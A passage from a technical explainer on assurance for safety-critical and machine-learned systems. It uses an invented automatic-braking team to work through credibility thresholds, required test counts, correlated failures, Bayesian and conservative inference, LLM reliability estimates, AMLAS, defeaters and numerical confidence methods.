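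Taking uncertainty into account directs work towards the models that need it most. But it also gives a team an incentive to underrate uncertainty, because a lower rating means less of the checking that might prove the team wrong. The top right-hand cell of DNV's scale is a useful safeguard because it marks a model as "not trusted" when high uncertainty is combined with a potentially catastrophic outcome. The Crater analysis of the foam would have fallen in that cell.

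### Who should choose the numbers?

Under all these methods, a model must meet a higher standard when more depends on it, but NASA, V&V 40 and the FDA's framework largely leave the user to choose the minimum scores or acceptable errors.

There are good reasons for this. NASA's standard covers everything from airflow to radiation, and Blattnig and colleagues argue that a single document couldn't hold enough technical detail to prescribe methods for all of it. A fixed threshold could also rule out models where they are most useful. Before a new spacecraft first lands on Mars, nobody can compare a simulation with the real spacecraft there, so the simulation can't score 4 for validation unless an even better model already qualifies. Managers may still have to use the simulation, and a score of 2 with a clear warning helps them more than a rule that every critical model must score 4.

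The argument against discretion is that the people choosing a threshold often need the model to pass. They may know roughly what evidence they can gather and choose a threshold to match. Two teams with equally critical models can then accept very different evidence, and both can say that they met their thresholds. The third acceptance rule in the ventilator study leaves a lot of room for judgement, since a sufficiently persuasive explanation can replace a numerical criterion.

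Discretion is easier to defend if someone independent of the developers approves the thresholds before the results are known, and if the developers have to explain any later change. NASA's technical authorities and the FDA's early meetings can provide such a check. The thresholds still depend on judgement, but the check makes them harder to lower after a disappointing test.

Suppose the braking team wants to use its driving simulator as the main evidence about rare accidents, and chooses a validation threshold of 3. The team has only compared the simulator with recordings from a similar car, so the score is 2 and the approval authority receives a warning. If the team had chosen a threshold of 2, the simulator would have passed. NASA's standard doesn't specify which threshold is right. Even a score of 3 wouldn't show whether the simulated stopping distances are wrong by 20 centimetres or 2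 metres, so the team also has to set a limit on that error in metres, based on how much error a pedestrian could survive.

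## Numerical targets and the amount of testing they demand

The braking team can set a maximum for how often the function may fail, instead of following a list of activities or setting a minimum score. This limit is lower when criticality is higher. The evidence is sufficient if tests show, with enough confidence, that the real failure probability is below the limit.

### From a tolerable failure rate to a number of tests

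*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives such limits by starting from a tolerable accident rate and working backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause an accident. The tolerable rate remains a judgement. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and researchers on self-driving cars often use human drivers as the benchmark.

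For functions that act only when needed, the strictest level in IEC 61508 allows no more than one failure in 10,000 demands (0.0001), as Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) note in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose the braking team adopts this limit and defines a demand as an encounter with a pedestrian whom the car would hit if it didn't brake. If 200,000 cars each have one such encounter in ten years, the limit still allows two failures a year.

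A function with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a function that is only just too unreliable to have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For a general confidence level C, it sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Rounding up gives the number of tests, all of which the function must pass:

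| Tolerable failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below p takes roughly 3/p tests without a failure, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence to 99% requires only about 50% more.

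A function that meets the limit can easily fail this examination. If its true failure probability is 0.00005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing 29,956 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure probability must be about 28 times lower than the limit. The team could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but it would then need about 47,400 tests. It can't make that decision after seeing the failure and still claim 95% confidence.

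### What counts as a test

The formula is valid only if the tests are independent, reflect real operating conditions, use one fixed model and include a reliable check of each result.

Independence is easy to overlook with video. Consecutive images tend to share the same errors, so the 300 images in ten seconds of film are closer to a single test than to the 300 independent tests that would be enough for a limit of 0.01. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, faced a similar problem when they tested each of three AI models ten times on each of nine chemical substances. They had 267 usable results, but they estimate that these were equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent tests.

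The tests must also contain each kind of encounter about as often as real driving does, a mix engineers call the operational profile. Thirty thousand tests with an adult dummy on a dry track support a claim only about those conditions. If the team retrains the detector halfway through, the earlier results apply to a different model.

Checking the result is hardest when the function has intervened. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, often with a simulation that may be wrong. If the check misses one failure in ten at random, the team can compensate with about 11% more tests, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the check always misses.

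### Why two parts at 0.01 may not add up to 0.0001

At 50 track tests a day, 29,956 tests would take about 600 days. The better radar seems to reduce the number of tests needed. If either the detector or the radar can trigger the brakes in time, the function misses a pedestrian only when both fail. Two failure probabilities of 0.01 multiply to 0.0001, so the team might test each part only 299 times.

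Werling and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain why redundancy saves testing. In a two-out-of-three vote like the one in BMW's design, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for uncertainty, the engineers estimate the sensors' failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.000011. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters instead of 1,000. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis.

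A small overlap can ruin the result. Suppose that very heavy rain occurs in 0.5% of the braking function's encounters, and that the detector and the radar both fail in 20% of those. Their joint failure probability from rain alone is

0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001

This is ten times the limit, even if the function works perfectly in all other weather. Yet each part can have an overall failure probability below 0.01. The 299 tests probably won't reveal the problem either. There is a 22% chance that they include no very heavy rain, and a 74% chance that they include no joint failure even if the team tests both parts in the same encounters.

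Before neural networks were common, software engineers had found that separately written programs may not fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of a million inputs, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a pedestrian in a dark coat on a wet night may be a hard case for any camera-based detector, regardless of who trained it.

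Testing two parts together can show that their failures aren't independent, but it can't establish independence for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

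### Where testing alone runs out

In 1993 Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to verify that a flight computer has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

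Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement recorded in six programs as engineers removed faults one by one. Finding the last fault that kept each program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

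Littlewood and Strigini also show that, for someone with no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but are little evidence about the next million. IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends statistical testing when developers validate software at its top safety integrity level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

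The limit is much less severe for rarely used functions. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system handles one input a month in use, testing to Butler and Finelli's flight-computer target takes only 16 days. They doubt that many real-time systems meet these conditions, because systems that receive inputs less often usually also take longer to process each one.

The braking function's two kinds of error therefore need very different amounts of testing. The function can miss a pedestrian only during an encounter, and testing 29,956 encounters is expensive but possible. False stops can happen at any time on the road. If the team allows one dangerous false stop in 10 million hours of driving, it needs about 30 million hours without one, which would take a thousand test cars driving eight hours a day about ten years.

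### Adding earlier evidence to the tests

A team usually has some evidence before the tests begin. It may have reviewed the training data, tried the detector in a simulator or built similar products. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. An assessor first states how likely each possible failure probability seems (the prior distribution), and then updates that distribution after the tests.

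Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the few beliefs they can justify, then calculate which distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues propose this approach for neural networks, basing the initial confidence on how developers built and verified the network.

Suppose the braking team is 90% confident, before the final tests, that the failure probability is no more than 0.00001. This is ten times stricter than the limit of 0.0001. If a is the initial confidence, t the stricter target and b the limit, Salako and Muhammad's result for n tests without a failure gives

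lowest justified confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The calculation assumes that a good function only just meets the stricter target and that a bad one only just exceeds the limit, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. With these invented numbers, the team reaches 95% confidence after 8,302 tests instead of 29,956. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence:

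| Initial confidence in the stricter target | Failure-free tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,715 |
| 80% | 17,312 |
| 90% | 8,302 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how easily a team could assume its conclusion. If the evidence justified only 50% initial confidence, 8,302 tests would raise that confidence to 68%, well short of the goal.

Past success is a weak basis for a high starting figure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who began with no opinion, and then saw n out of n comparable projects succeed, should give the next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90%, the braking team would need eight earlier detectors that had all been shown to meet the stricter target. Few companies have such a record, and it would be hard to show that the ninth detector was similar enough to the other eight.

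A distribution that looks neutral can also make an assessor overconfident. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad consider how many failure-free demands a system must handle before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor regards every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 are enough. If the assessor keeps only three broad statements from that distribution and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where the statements' boundaries lie. The first number is lower because it relies on details of the distribution that nobody had justified.

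A single failure can reduce justified confidence far more than the simple formula suggests. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers. Suppose an assessor can't rule out that a good detector would almost never make one of these errors. If the detector then makes that error, the worst-case interpretation is that it isn't a good detector, and justified confidence drops to zero however many successes follow. An assessor with evidence that good detectors occasionally make both kinds of error can recover confidence, but may need many more tests. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the calculation can look conservative and still be much too optimistic. The braking team should therefore record whether each failure was a missed pedestrian or a false stop.

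Salako and Muhammad show that, if the tests may not be independent, worst-case confidence first rises with each success but eventually falls again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows the same effect. A very long run without a failure can mean that the system is reliable or that the tests all resemble each other. For example, thousands of successful encounters from one dry summer could fit either explanation.

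### Reliability assessment for learned components

Dong and colleagues developed one of the first reliability assessments for learned classifiers that combines the operational profile with robustness, which is how well a classifier copes with small changes to its input. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how likely a real input is to fall into each cell.
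3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

The demonstration used points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when more likely cells counted more, so this classifier did worse where inputs were common, which an unweighted robustness score would not have shown.

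But the classifier got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is that the method counts the classifier's own majority answer as correct in cells without data, so a classifier that is consistently wrong in such a cell appears perfect there. The stated upper bound of 0.4899%, at 97.5% confidence, is also doubtful. It agrees with the paper's formula only if the figure listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

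Photographs have far too many possible cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features and test a sample of cells. They also assume that the data set reflects real use, although they acknowledge that developers often deliberately include as many rare objects as common ones in training data.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cells with kinds of task. Its method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into domains such as coding and subdomains such as coding in Python. Results in one subdomain influence the estimates for related ones, and the user's mix of tasks determines the weights. The assessor supplies a range of prior distributions instead of one, so the result is also a range. It can be expressed as the probability of completing a given number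 of future tasks without a failure.

The accuracy a user sees depends heavily on their mix of tasks. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading tests in the HIP-LLM evaluation. A user with 90% of their tasks of the first kind and 10% of the second would see 87% accuracy, and a user with the opposite mix would see 59%. HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session without memory, so it doesn't suit agents that carry out long chains of dependent steps.

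Tunctürk and colleagues extended the method to several models that vote. Three models read pages from a European chemicals database and listed the hazard statements for each substance. A statement went into the final answer if a majority reported it. The models date from 2025, so the failure rates don't represent newer ones, but the comparison is still useful:

| System | Failures, one hazard statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
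|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, measured directly | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

Voting protected users from the worst model but wasn't clearly better than using the best one alone. The system also fails whenever the voting mechanism does, so its failure rate can't be lower than the mechanism's. If the mechanism failed on 5% of demands, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

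The calculated range was too pessimistic here. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have failed together in about three runs, but the vote failed only once. Models that tend to fail on different substances can do better together than independence predicts, and models with a shared weakness can do worse. The calculation allows only for shared causes that make all three models fail at once, although a majority vote also fails when a shared cause makes just two of them fail.

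These ranges are also too narrow for a sample of nine substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for the best model widened to 0.4–33.5% and the range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. The two overlap so much that we can't tell from this evidence which system is more reliable.

### Rare cases and changing streets

A model's failure probability can rise above the limit when the conditions of use change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the braking function fails in 0.002% of encounters by day and 0.04% at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the overall failure probability is 0.000058, which is within the limit. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a place where 30% happen at night, the probability rises to 0.000134 and exceeds the limit. The team can recalculate this without new tests if it has kept separate results for day and night,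 and if night-time encounters are similar in both places.

Separate tests also help with rare conditions. To keep joint failures in very heavy rain to half the overall limit, the team must show that they occur in less than 1% of encounters in such rain. That takes 299 failure-free tests in those conditions, which would take about 59,800 encounters to collect in ordinary driving. A weakness as serious as the 20% joint failure rate would probably appear within the first 14 of these tests. But failures in all other conditions must then stay within the other half of the limit, and showing that takes nearly 60,000 more tests. Targeted testing can therefore find a suspected weakness with few tests, but the overall claim still requires many, and targeted testing can't help with a condition that nobody has thought of.

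A function can meet an overall limit on failures and still put a small group in serious danger. The team's photographs showed 40 wheelchair users among 200,000 pedestrians, or one in 5,000. If wheelchair users make up the same share of encounters, missing one in four of them would add only 0.00005 to the overall failure probability, and the function could still meet the limit. To rule this out, the team needs a separate limit for wheelchair users. Showing that the function meets even a limit of 0.01, a hundred times looser than the overall one, would take 299 failure-free encounters with wheelchair users, more than seven times the number in the photographs.

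## Judging the evidence for each part and for the whole model

The braking team now has test results, credibility scores and completed checklists. These are in different units, so the team can't add them up. Someone has to judge whether the evidence for each part gives as much confidence as that part's criticality requires, and then whether the evidence for all the parts together justifies switching the function on.

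### A standard of proof for each level

Hawkins and Kelly explain explicitly how criticality should decide whether the evidence is sufficient. They wrote their 2012 framework for defence projects with many software suppliers. Some suppliers had called their software safe without demonstrating it, and the manufacturers had to do expensive extra work.

A supplier's risk argument has to cover the same five points at every level of criticality: the four principles that apply to any safety-related software, and the absence of dangerous coding errors such as division by zero. The confidence argument is what changes with criticality. For the claim that the software meets its safety requirements, the framework sets these standards:

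| Criticality | What the supplier must provide | Uncertainty that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Absolute assurance" that the software will always meet the requirements in its defined setting | None |
| High | All reasonably practicable steps to demonstrate this | Some, if it is unlikely to lead to a violation |
| Medium | Steps to demonstrate this | Could lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances |
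| Low | Steps to demonstrate that the software will meet the requirements | Could lead to a violation, but not one expected in normal operation |

This scale is more useful for judging sufficiency than a checklist of completed work, because the assessor has to rate the doubt that remains and so ask what could still go wrong. Even at medium criticality, a team has to know the circumstances in which its software might fail, not just its average failure rate.

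No test result could meet the top row's standard for a learned model. Even if the braking team knew that its detector's failure probability was exactly 0.0001, the detector would still sometimes fail. The standard is more realistic for the pre-processing code, because engineers might prove that it never passes on an old image, although a proof also rests on assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to judge a critical learned component by the wording for high criticality and to record that decision openly.

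Hawkins and Kelly provide wording like this for four of their five points, but not for whether the safety requirements are right. This gap matters because wrong requirements sent the Airbus off the runway at Warsaw.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

The framework also lists the weaknesses of each type of evidence. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Evidence | Limits | Example in the braking function |
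|---|---|---|
| Testing | The tests may not trigger every possible output | No test includes a person lying in the road |
| Analysis | It depends on assumptions about the model and hardware, and an informal analysis may not be repeatable | A timing calculation assumes that the processor never overheats |
| Design and code reviews | They can't directly show that the software meets a requirement, and they find errors only in what someone has documented | Nobody wrote down a requirement about wheelchairs, so nobody reviews one |
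| Hazard analysis | It is partly subjective and may not be exhaustive | Nobody thinks of a camera glitch that repeats an old image |
| Field experience | It may not have exposed every error, and the setting may differ | The radar's good record comes from a taller car |

An assessor also has to decide how far to trust each item. Hawkins and Kelly use five tests, with the same criteria for high and medium criticality:

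| Test | Critical | High or medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A separate organisation | A separate department | A separate person |
| People | Experts who can handle novel situations | Practitioners who need no detailed supervision | Supervised practitioners |
| Method | Systematic reasoning that it achieves the required outcome | Objective acceptance criteria | Few or no objective criteria |
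| Audit | By another organisation | By another department | By the people who did the work |
| Tools | Systematic reasoning that they work correctly | Evidence that they work correctly | Little or no evidence |

For a learned detector, the tools include the software for labelling photographs and the driving simulator. A fault in either could make the results look better than they are.

Evidence can pass all five tests and still be irrelevant, so the assessor has to check its relevance separately for each claim. This includes evidence for software that a supplier developed earlier under another standard. The framework requires the supplier to show how that evidence supports each of the five points and to plan how to fill any gaps.

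### Confidence arguments for a learned component

Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS, a method Hawkins later helped to develop for building safety arguments about machine-learned components. Developers draw the argument as a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. They mark an "assurance claim point" wherever the tree refers to the data or the trained model, and attach a separate argument there for why the data or the training process is good enough. Test results support the safety claim directly, but developers also have to argue that the test data and test equipment are adequate.

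Examining a detector's training data is useful even after the detector has passed its tests, because the tests cover only a sample of possible images. Good data and a sound training process give some reason to expect that the detector will also handle the images between the tested ones.

The argument about data covers four properties:

- **Relevance:** do the data resemble what the model will encounter?
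- **Completeness:** do they include all the conditions that matter?
- **Accuracy:** are the measurements and labels right?
- **Balance:** are there enough examples of each class?

In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the photographs come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. The argument then needs evidence that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

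The developers log their training choices and the reasons for them. In the example, they train many candidate models, find several that meet the requirements on an internal test set, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

Other people then verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not used. These data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The verifiers can also add simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare the fog density at that point with the density expected on the road. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that small changes to an image won't change the model's output, but the techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

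Developers need to justify the performance requirement itself. The safety requirements in the example allow the detector to miss a sign in 5% of frames, report an imaginary one in fewer than 1%, and misplace a sign by up to 1.2 metres. Developers usually measure detectors by mean average precision, a single score that reflects all three kinds of error, and the example requires at least 0.90. A detector might reach 0.90 with very few false signs but too many missed ones, so the developers have to show that this score guarantees that the detector meets each of the three limits.

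AMLAS organises the argument well, but its templates use the word "sufficient" without tying it to a level of criticality. A team could use Hawkins and Kelly's standards to make that connection, for instance by asking whether any remaining doubt about the completeness of the photographs is unlikely to lead to a missed pedestrian.

Even a thorough argument of this kind leaves more uncertainty than engineers accept in conventional safety-critical software. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of that uncertainty to identify extensions to conventional assurance. They say only that these extensions, combined in one framework, may go some way towards narrowing the gap. If they are right, a team can take every reasonably practicable step with its detector and still have less confidence in it than in the conventional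 software beside it. The verdict should show the approval authority that difference, because the team's effort doesn't make up for it.

### Looking for reasons to doubt a claim

So far, the assessor has checked whether the evidence supports a claim. *Assurance 2.0* adds a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support unsound. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, such as a case where the detector missed a man pushing a pram. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if every pedestrian in the tests wore a bright jacket, the results may not apply to people in dark coats.

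According to *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the work is complete when the team has defeated every defeater, or has accepted it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. The conclusion should also be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change it. Bloomfield and Rushby require a logically sound argument at every level of criticality, but they allow lower thresholds for evidence and rigour for less risky items.

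Suppose a tester suggests that the pre-processing code might pass on an old image. The team can defeat this objection by proving that the code rejects repeated images. If it can't, it would mark the claim as unsupported under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false and may need only more evidence, while a false claim calls for a change to the design or to the claim.

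The rule depends on how thoroughly a team searches for objections. A team that looks for an afternoon will run out of them sooner than one that looks for a month, and both can say that none remain. Teams can also pad the record with objections that are easy to dismiss, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating", so the number of defeated objections is poor evidence that an argument is sound. The paper recommends recording the reasoning and assumptions behind each objection and its potential impact, particularly when someone dismisses it. It would be better to make the search depend on criticality, for example by requiring people from another organisation to attack the argument for a critical part.

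Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure they use is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the detector recognises wheelchair users. A good detector misses one in 1,000 and a bad one misses one in four. The good detector has a 96% chance of passing 40 tests with wheelchair users, and the bad one has about a 0.001% chance, so a perfect result favours the claim by roughly 95,000 to 1. If all 40 tests use people on foot, both detectors are equally likely to pass. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the tests provide no evidence about wheelchair users at all.

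*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes supporting evidence, defeaters and residual doubts as three different perspectives on confidence, and argues against reducing confidence to any single measurement. However, people who have to approve a whole system often want a single measurement.

### Combining the parts

Suppose the claim that the braking function is safe depends on ten smaller claims all being true, and the team is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the team's confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are only ever false together, for example because they all depend on the same test equipment, and 50% if no two are ever false at once, because the ten 5% chances of being false then add up.

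To be 95% confident in the whole, the team would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. That figure is almost the same whether the claims are independent or the doubts add up, so how the claims are related matters much less at high levels of confidence.

A simpler approach is to grade each part and give the whole model the lowest grade. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prototype for outside assessors that includes a maturity matrix, which compares an AI system's development and results with best practice at every stage. Using the lowest of such ratings as the overall grade prevents excellent documentation from hiding poor data.

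Judging the whole model by its worst part is the most optimistic rule for combining claims that all have to be true, even though it looks cautious. Applied to the ten claims, it gives 95%, the top of the possible range. A failing worst part is therefore a good reason to reject a system, but a passing one is only weak support for accepting it. The assessor should also compare each part with its own requirement before looking for the worst, so that limited evidence for the dashboard icon doesn't block the braking function when the icon needs no more.

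Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidences or add up doubts, but they no longer recommend either for general use. The results always come out very low for a large argument and hardly depend on what the argument is. Their new method chooses the calculation according to why a claim has several supporting claims:

| How the supporting claims are related | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
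| They use independent methods to support the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 95% from testing and 90% from analysis: 5% × 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, so confidence is 99.5% |
| They cover separate hazards or conditions | Average them, weighted by share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| One covers only doubts that another has already removed | Take the highest | 95% and 90% give 95% |

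They then multiply the result by their confidence that the step itself is sound. In the testing and analysis example, they are only 90% sure that the two methods are independent enough, so the total drops from 99.5% to just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This total is too low, because the team would still have the 95% from testing if the methods turned out not to be independent. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

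### Should anyone trust the numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. They reproduced the worked examples from the original papers where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

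In one method, an assessor scores how far each item of evidence is sufficient or insufficient, and formulas carry the scores up to the main claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument about 21 hazards:

| Version of the argument | Calculated sufficiency of the safety claim |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| Very bad evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| The same bad evidence, but with 19 other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

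In the second version, good evidence about other hazards almost hides a serious problem, and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. The third version has the same system and evidence and changes only how hazards are counted, but the method rates its argument as unacceptable.

Another method put confidence in a system's safety at 90% when the assessor was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and still at 86% when the assessor was almost certain that it was incomplete.

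Graydon and Holloway also point out that nobody has reliable data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, so the inputs are mostly expert opinion. Few of the papers explain how to turn the result into a decision, such as whether the approval authority should say yes when the result is 80%.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample doesn't show that a method usually gives bad answers. But they put the burden of proof on the people proposing the method, and they found little evidence in its favour. The best evidence included an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

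The case for numbers is that words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also note that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were much too reassuring, while engineers were seriously worried about the O-rings in cold weather.

Bloomfield and Rushby say their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The formulas alone don't prevent the masking problem. If 21 equally weighted hazards each have 95% confidence and confidence in one drops to 5%, the weighted average falls only to about 91%. The protection comes from checking the logic and resolving the defeaters before calculating anything. Assessors should therefore stop at the hazard with bad evidence before they calculate the average. An organisation that copied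 the formulas but skipped the search for defeaters would lose this protection.

Two papers from 2026 deal with narrower complaints. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, try to make the meaning of each calculation explicit. They replace a single confidence figure with three that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable results and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are

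belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This helps separate missing evidence from bad evidence. A detector that succeeds in four of four tests gets a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.33, so it needs more tests. A detector that succeeds in 28 of 40 tests also gets a belief of 0.67, but most of the remaining 0.33 is disbelief, so the detector needs improvement.

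Herd and colleagues then assign a rule to every link in the argument. Assessors must state whether sources of evidence are independent, how strongly each premise supports its conclusion, and where they have allowed for an assumption, so that they don't count the same doubt twice. This makes disagreements easier to find, but it doesn't ensure that the inputs fit the claim. For example, 40 successes in 40 tests give a belief of 0.95, but that is far too few tests to show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100.

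Graydon and Holloway had also doubted that such methods were practical for large arguments. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the work for an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence, close to the average of six published examples. With sensible default settings, Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, would take about 13 hours, and two established methods would take 14 and 26 hours.

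These are modelled estimates, and they depend heavily on the assumption that an assessor needs five minutes for each judgement about evidence. For Certus, these judgements take 11 of the 13 hours. If each took an hour, the total would be about 134 hours. Still, a competent assessor has to read the evidence anyway, and entering it into a calculation seems to add only modest work, so time is not the main obstacle.

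The accuracy of numerical confidence is still in doubt. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different people get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Herd and colleagues illustrate their approach with a simple example, and Diemert and Weber study only effort, so neither paper resolves this doubt. Until someone does, numerical confidence is useful for comparing options and finding the weakest point in an argument, but it is a poor basis for approving a critical system.

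### Comparing maturity with a target

An assessor can also compare what an organisation has achieved with a target set by criticality, without calculating the probability that anything is true. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, apply this idea to audits under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A normal audit finds out whether an organisation meets each requirement. CEDAR-42001 keeps that result and adds a second assessment for each of 159 audit questions:

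1. The assessor scores the practice from 0 to 4 on traceability, consistent use, monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system.
2. Fixed rules turn the scores into one of five maturity levels: initial, repeatable, defined, managed or optimised.
3. The rules set a target level from the potential impact and whether the practice is critical for safety or security.
4. The record shows the gap, the weakness that prevents the next level, and a recommended action.

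Surve and colleagues tested the method on an invented company that runs mobile robots. The company met the standard's requirements on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%). Only 49 of those 143 practices (34.3%) counted as high assurance, which required an average score of at least 2.5 across monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Six of the 49 had at least one score below 2, so they would not have counted if every score had to be at least 2.

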